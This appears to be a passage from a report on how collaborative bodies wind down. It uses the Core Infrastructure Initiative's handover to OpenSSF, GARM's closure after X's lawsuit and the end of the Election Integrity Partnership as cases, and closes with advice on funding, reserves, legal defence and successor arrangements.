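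Within three weeks the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected projects, such as the software that synchronizes computers' clocks. It also created a badge for projects that follow good security practice and began a census of the most widely used open-source software.

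The three-year pledges covered the period when Heartbleed was still recent. After that, a small fund for selected projects looked inadequate, because a typical company's software contained hundreds of open-source components and any of them could have a similar flaw. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative with a coalition started by GitHub to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

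| | Core Infrastructure Initiative | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1.3 million a year in first pledges | More than $10 million a year in commitments by October 2021 |
| Payers | 13 technology companies at the start | Technology and security companies, and banks |
| Main work | Grants and audits for a few critical projects | Common tools, training and standards, as well as grants |
| Who takes part | Mostly funders and the projects they chose | Open working groups of companies and volunteers |

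Commitments therefore grew almost eightfold. In May 2022, after another serious flaw was found in a widely used component, OpenSSF published a two-year plan that would cost about $150 million, but companies initially pledged only $30 million. AI companies have since become funders too. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

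More money hasn't closed the gap that Heartbleed exposed. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that a test was running half a second too slowly and discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool. Someone had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz before hiding it there. OpenSSF hadn't prevented this, and probably no organization could watch every small project closely enough to do so.

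The change still succeeded as a handover. The same host ran both bodies, so nobody had to move contracts or open a new bank account, and the badge continued under OpenSSF's name. Members who wanted a wider scope created a new body rather than expanding the old one, which matches Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding about technical organisations. Funders of a narrow emergency project could plan for this by asking, about a year before their pledges end, whether the problem has turned out to be larger than the project.

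### How GARM closed in two days

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association based in Brussels, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in June 2019. Advertisers were embarrassed that their advertisements had appeared next to terrorist videos and other harmful material, and the Christchurch attack had happened three months earlier. GARM's members included large advertisers, the agencies that buy advertising for them, and platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They wrote common definitions of harmful content and set a minimum standard, or "floor", to identify content that no advertisement should support.

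After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many companies stopped advertising on it. On 10 July 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing GARM of organising boycotts to silence disfavoured views. The report cited emails in which GARM's leader and some members had discussed particular outlets. X had announced at the start of July that it was rejoining GARM, but on 6 August it sued the federation, CVS Health, Mars, Ørsted and Unilever in Texas.

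X claimed that GARM's members had agreed to withhold billions of dollars in advertising until Twitter followed GARM's standards, and that this was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act. The defendants replied that the standards were voluntary, that each advertiser had decided for itself where to advertise, and that companies had obvious reasons of their own to avoid a site that had just cut its moderation staff.

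On 8 August, two days after the suit, the federation told its members it was closing GARM. It said the allegations misrepresented GARM's work and had drained its finances, and that it would fight the case in court. Closing GARM saved the cost of running it but did not end the lawsuit, because X had sued the federation. That October, X dropped Unilever from the suit after reaching an agreement with it, then added other companies as defendants, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

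In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case, ruling that X hadn't shown the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent. X could appeal but could not file the same claims again. GARM had closed 19 months earlier.

Meanwhile, the federal government took up a similar theory. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic only on condition that it not agree with others to direct advertising away from publishers because of their political views. In April 2026 the commission announced settlements with three other large agency groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, which it had accused of agreeing on common standards for where advertisements could appear. An advertiser that wanted to revive GARM would therefore face more legal risk than Judge Boyle's ruling alone suggests.

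GARM's critics had a reasonable concern. A handful of agency groups buy a large share of the world's advertising, and if they all apply the same minimum standard, a publisher that falls below it has few other buyers. GARM could have reduced this danger by discussing only definitions and never naming an outlet. But the speed of its closure had more to do with money than with the strength of the case against it. A small non-profit that can't afford to wait for a ruling may have to give up work that a court would later have allowed.

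### Two accounts of the Election Integrity Partnership

The Election Integrity Partnership was a research project, not an alliance of companies, but it depended on companies' cooperation. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public founded it in July 2020 with the analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. About 120 people, many of them students, looked for false claims about fraud and how to vote in that year's US election. They published quick analyses and reported some posts to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and other platforms.

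Platforms labelled, removed or restricted 35 per cent of the links the partnership shared with them, according to its final report. The universities repeated the project on a smaller scale for the 2022 midterm elections.

Critics describe the partnership as a way for officials to get around the First Amendment, which stops the government from suppressing lawful speech. In November 2023 the Republican staff of a House subcommittee reported that the partnership had begun at the request of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and had passed officials' complaints to the platforms. The staff accused it of targeting mainly conservatives, including people who had posted jokes or true information. Two private plaintiffs, including the founder of the website The Gateway Pundit, had sued the researchers in May 2023.

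The researchers deny this account. They say the idea came from students who had interned at CISA and noticed that nobody was following election rumours across platforms, and that the government paid for none of the work in 2020. They had no power to remove anything, and the platforms applied their own rules. They also dispute the claim that they censored 22 million tweets. That was the number of tweets in the largest rumours they studied afterwards, while they had reported fewer than 5,000 links.

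The courts didn't decide between these accounts. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred several agencies from working with the partnership to suppress lawful speech, but an appeals court removed that part of the order in September. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the people suing the government had no standing, because they hadn't shown that officials caused the platforms' decisions about their posts. The Court didn't rule on when contact between officials and platforms becomes unlawful.

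That month, Stanford confirmed that the partnership had finished its work after the 2022 elections and that the observatory wouldn't study the 2024 election or later ones. The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had already left, and Stanford didn't renew research manager Renée DiResta's contract. The newsletter Platformer reported that the lawsuits had cost Stanford millions of dollars. Stanford disputed that it was dismantling the observatory and said that its work on child safety would continue.

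Stanford's statement is accurate in that each round of the project ended with an election. But the partners had run the project in two elections in a row, and the University of Washington kept studying election rumours in 2024 without Stanford. The joint project would therefore probably have continued if the legal pressure had been weaker.

Even if the researchers' account is entirely accurate, the project had an avoidable weakness. It used one ticket system to receive reports from election officials, study rumours and tell platforms about posts, so an outsider could easily suspect that an official's complaint had led to a removal. If the project had made each report public when it sent it to a platform, and named the source, both the critics and the researchers would have had better evidence.

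### What to arrange before a crisis

All the choices below are easier to make while members are on good terms. A body that starts looking for lawyers and new funders after losing its main one has already lost much of its bargaining power.

A body is safer with several funders than with one. Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year. A body with one funder has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its money that year. A body with four equal funders that can manage on three has about a 5 per cent chance of getting into trouble, because at least two would have to leave in the same year. This assumes that funders leave for unrelated reasons. A lawsuit like X's can frighten all of them at once, so at least one should come from outside the industry, such as a foundation. Relying on a single funder is dangerous even when it is a government, as CVE's near-lapse in 2025 shows.

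**Reserves.** If a lawsuit halved the income of a body that spends $250,000 a month, the body would need about $2.4 million in reserve, plus legal fees, to last 19 months. That is the time between GARM's closure and the ruling. Few new bodies can save that much. A smaller reserve, enough for perhaps six months, would at least let the staff transfer the work properly instead of closing within days.

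**Legal defence.** Founders should ask an insurer in writing whether its policy covers antitrust claims, because many policies exclude or limit them. They could also agree in advance how members will share the cost of defending the body, and whether former members must still pay for claims about the period when they belonged. Making the body a separate legal entity gives a parent organisation some protection. A body inside a large host can instead draw on the host's lawyers and money, which helped Stanford's researchers keep going for longer than GARM. But a host has other interests to protect and may decide that one project isn't worth the trouble.

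The charter should name an organisation that may take over the work, and that organisation should agree to the role and keep a current copy of whatever it would need. It also needs the right to use members' data, since a company that gave information to one body may not have given permission to pass it to another. The successor will need money from the first day, so members could set aside part of the closing reserve for it.

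A collaboration could set an end date, say after four years, and close then unless two-thirds of its members vote to renew it. This would have answered the question the Conficker volunteers kept asking. It would also let the collaboration close without a special decision, so nobody would have to admit failure. The risk is that the date arrives when attention is low and members let useful work lapse to save a small fee. Members should therefore vote a year before the end date, with an outside review to consult, so that they have time to arrange a handover.

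The Conficker group kept its data at a university, so rivals could share it without giving it to a competitor, and researchers could still use it years later. For sensitive material, a court-style archive with strict access would be safer than publication. Founders should also decide early how long to keep emails and reports. Deleting old records on a regular schedule is usually lawful, but deleting them once a lawsuit or subpoena is likely can be a serious offence.

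In the 2026 brief on vitality, Gray separates organisations whose members don't want them to act from those whose staff can't do what members want. More money helps only the second kind. A funder asked to rescue a quiet collaboration can test which kind it is by offering to pay for one specific project if the members supply the data and people. If they don't, there is little point in paying for the office.

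### When closing is a success

Gray also notes that decline can be an appropriate way to wind down an organisation that has fulfilled its purpose. But almost any organisation can describe its closure this way afterwards. Founders can make that claim easier to check by writing down at the start what would count as finishing the work.

For the Conficker group, such a condition might have been that the worm's author had sent no orders for a year and that fewer than 100,000 computers were still infected. By the spring of 2010, the group would have met the first part, but millions of computers were still infected. Members could then have closed the emergency group and handed the cleanup to internet providers, with a clear record of what remained to be done.

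Closure can also be a success if another body or a law does the same work at least as well. The Core Infrastructure Initiative's closure was a success in this sense because OpenSSF took over its tasks with more money. Replacing a pledge with a law also counts, provided that the law covers the same companies. GARM's closure doesn't count, since no other body took over as a place where advertisers and platforms could agree on definitions. People who thought GARM was a cartel will still regard its closure as a success for the public, though not for its members.

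The Election Integrity Partnership is harder to classify. Its stated task ended with each election, and part of the research continued at the University of Washington. But researchers at several institutions and staff at competing platforms lost the single place where they compared what they were seeing. Whether that loss matters depends on how much harm voting rumours do and how often the platforms would have caught them without help, and the partnership measured neither in its reports.
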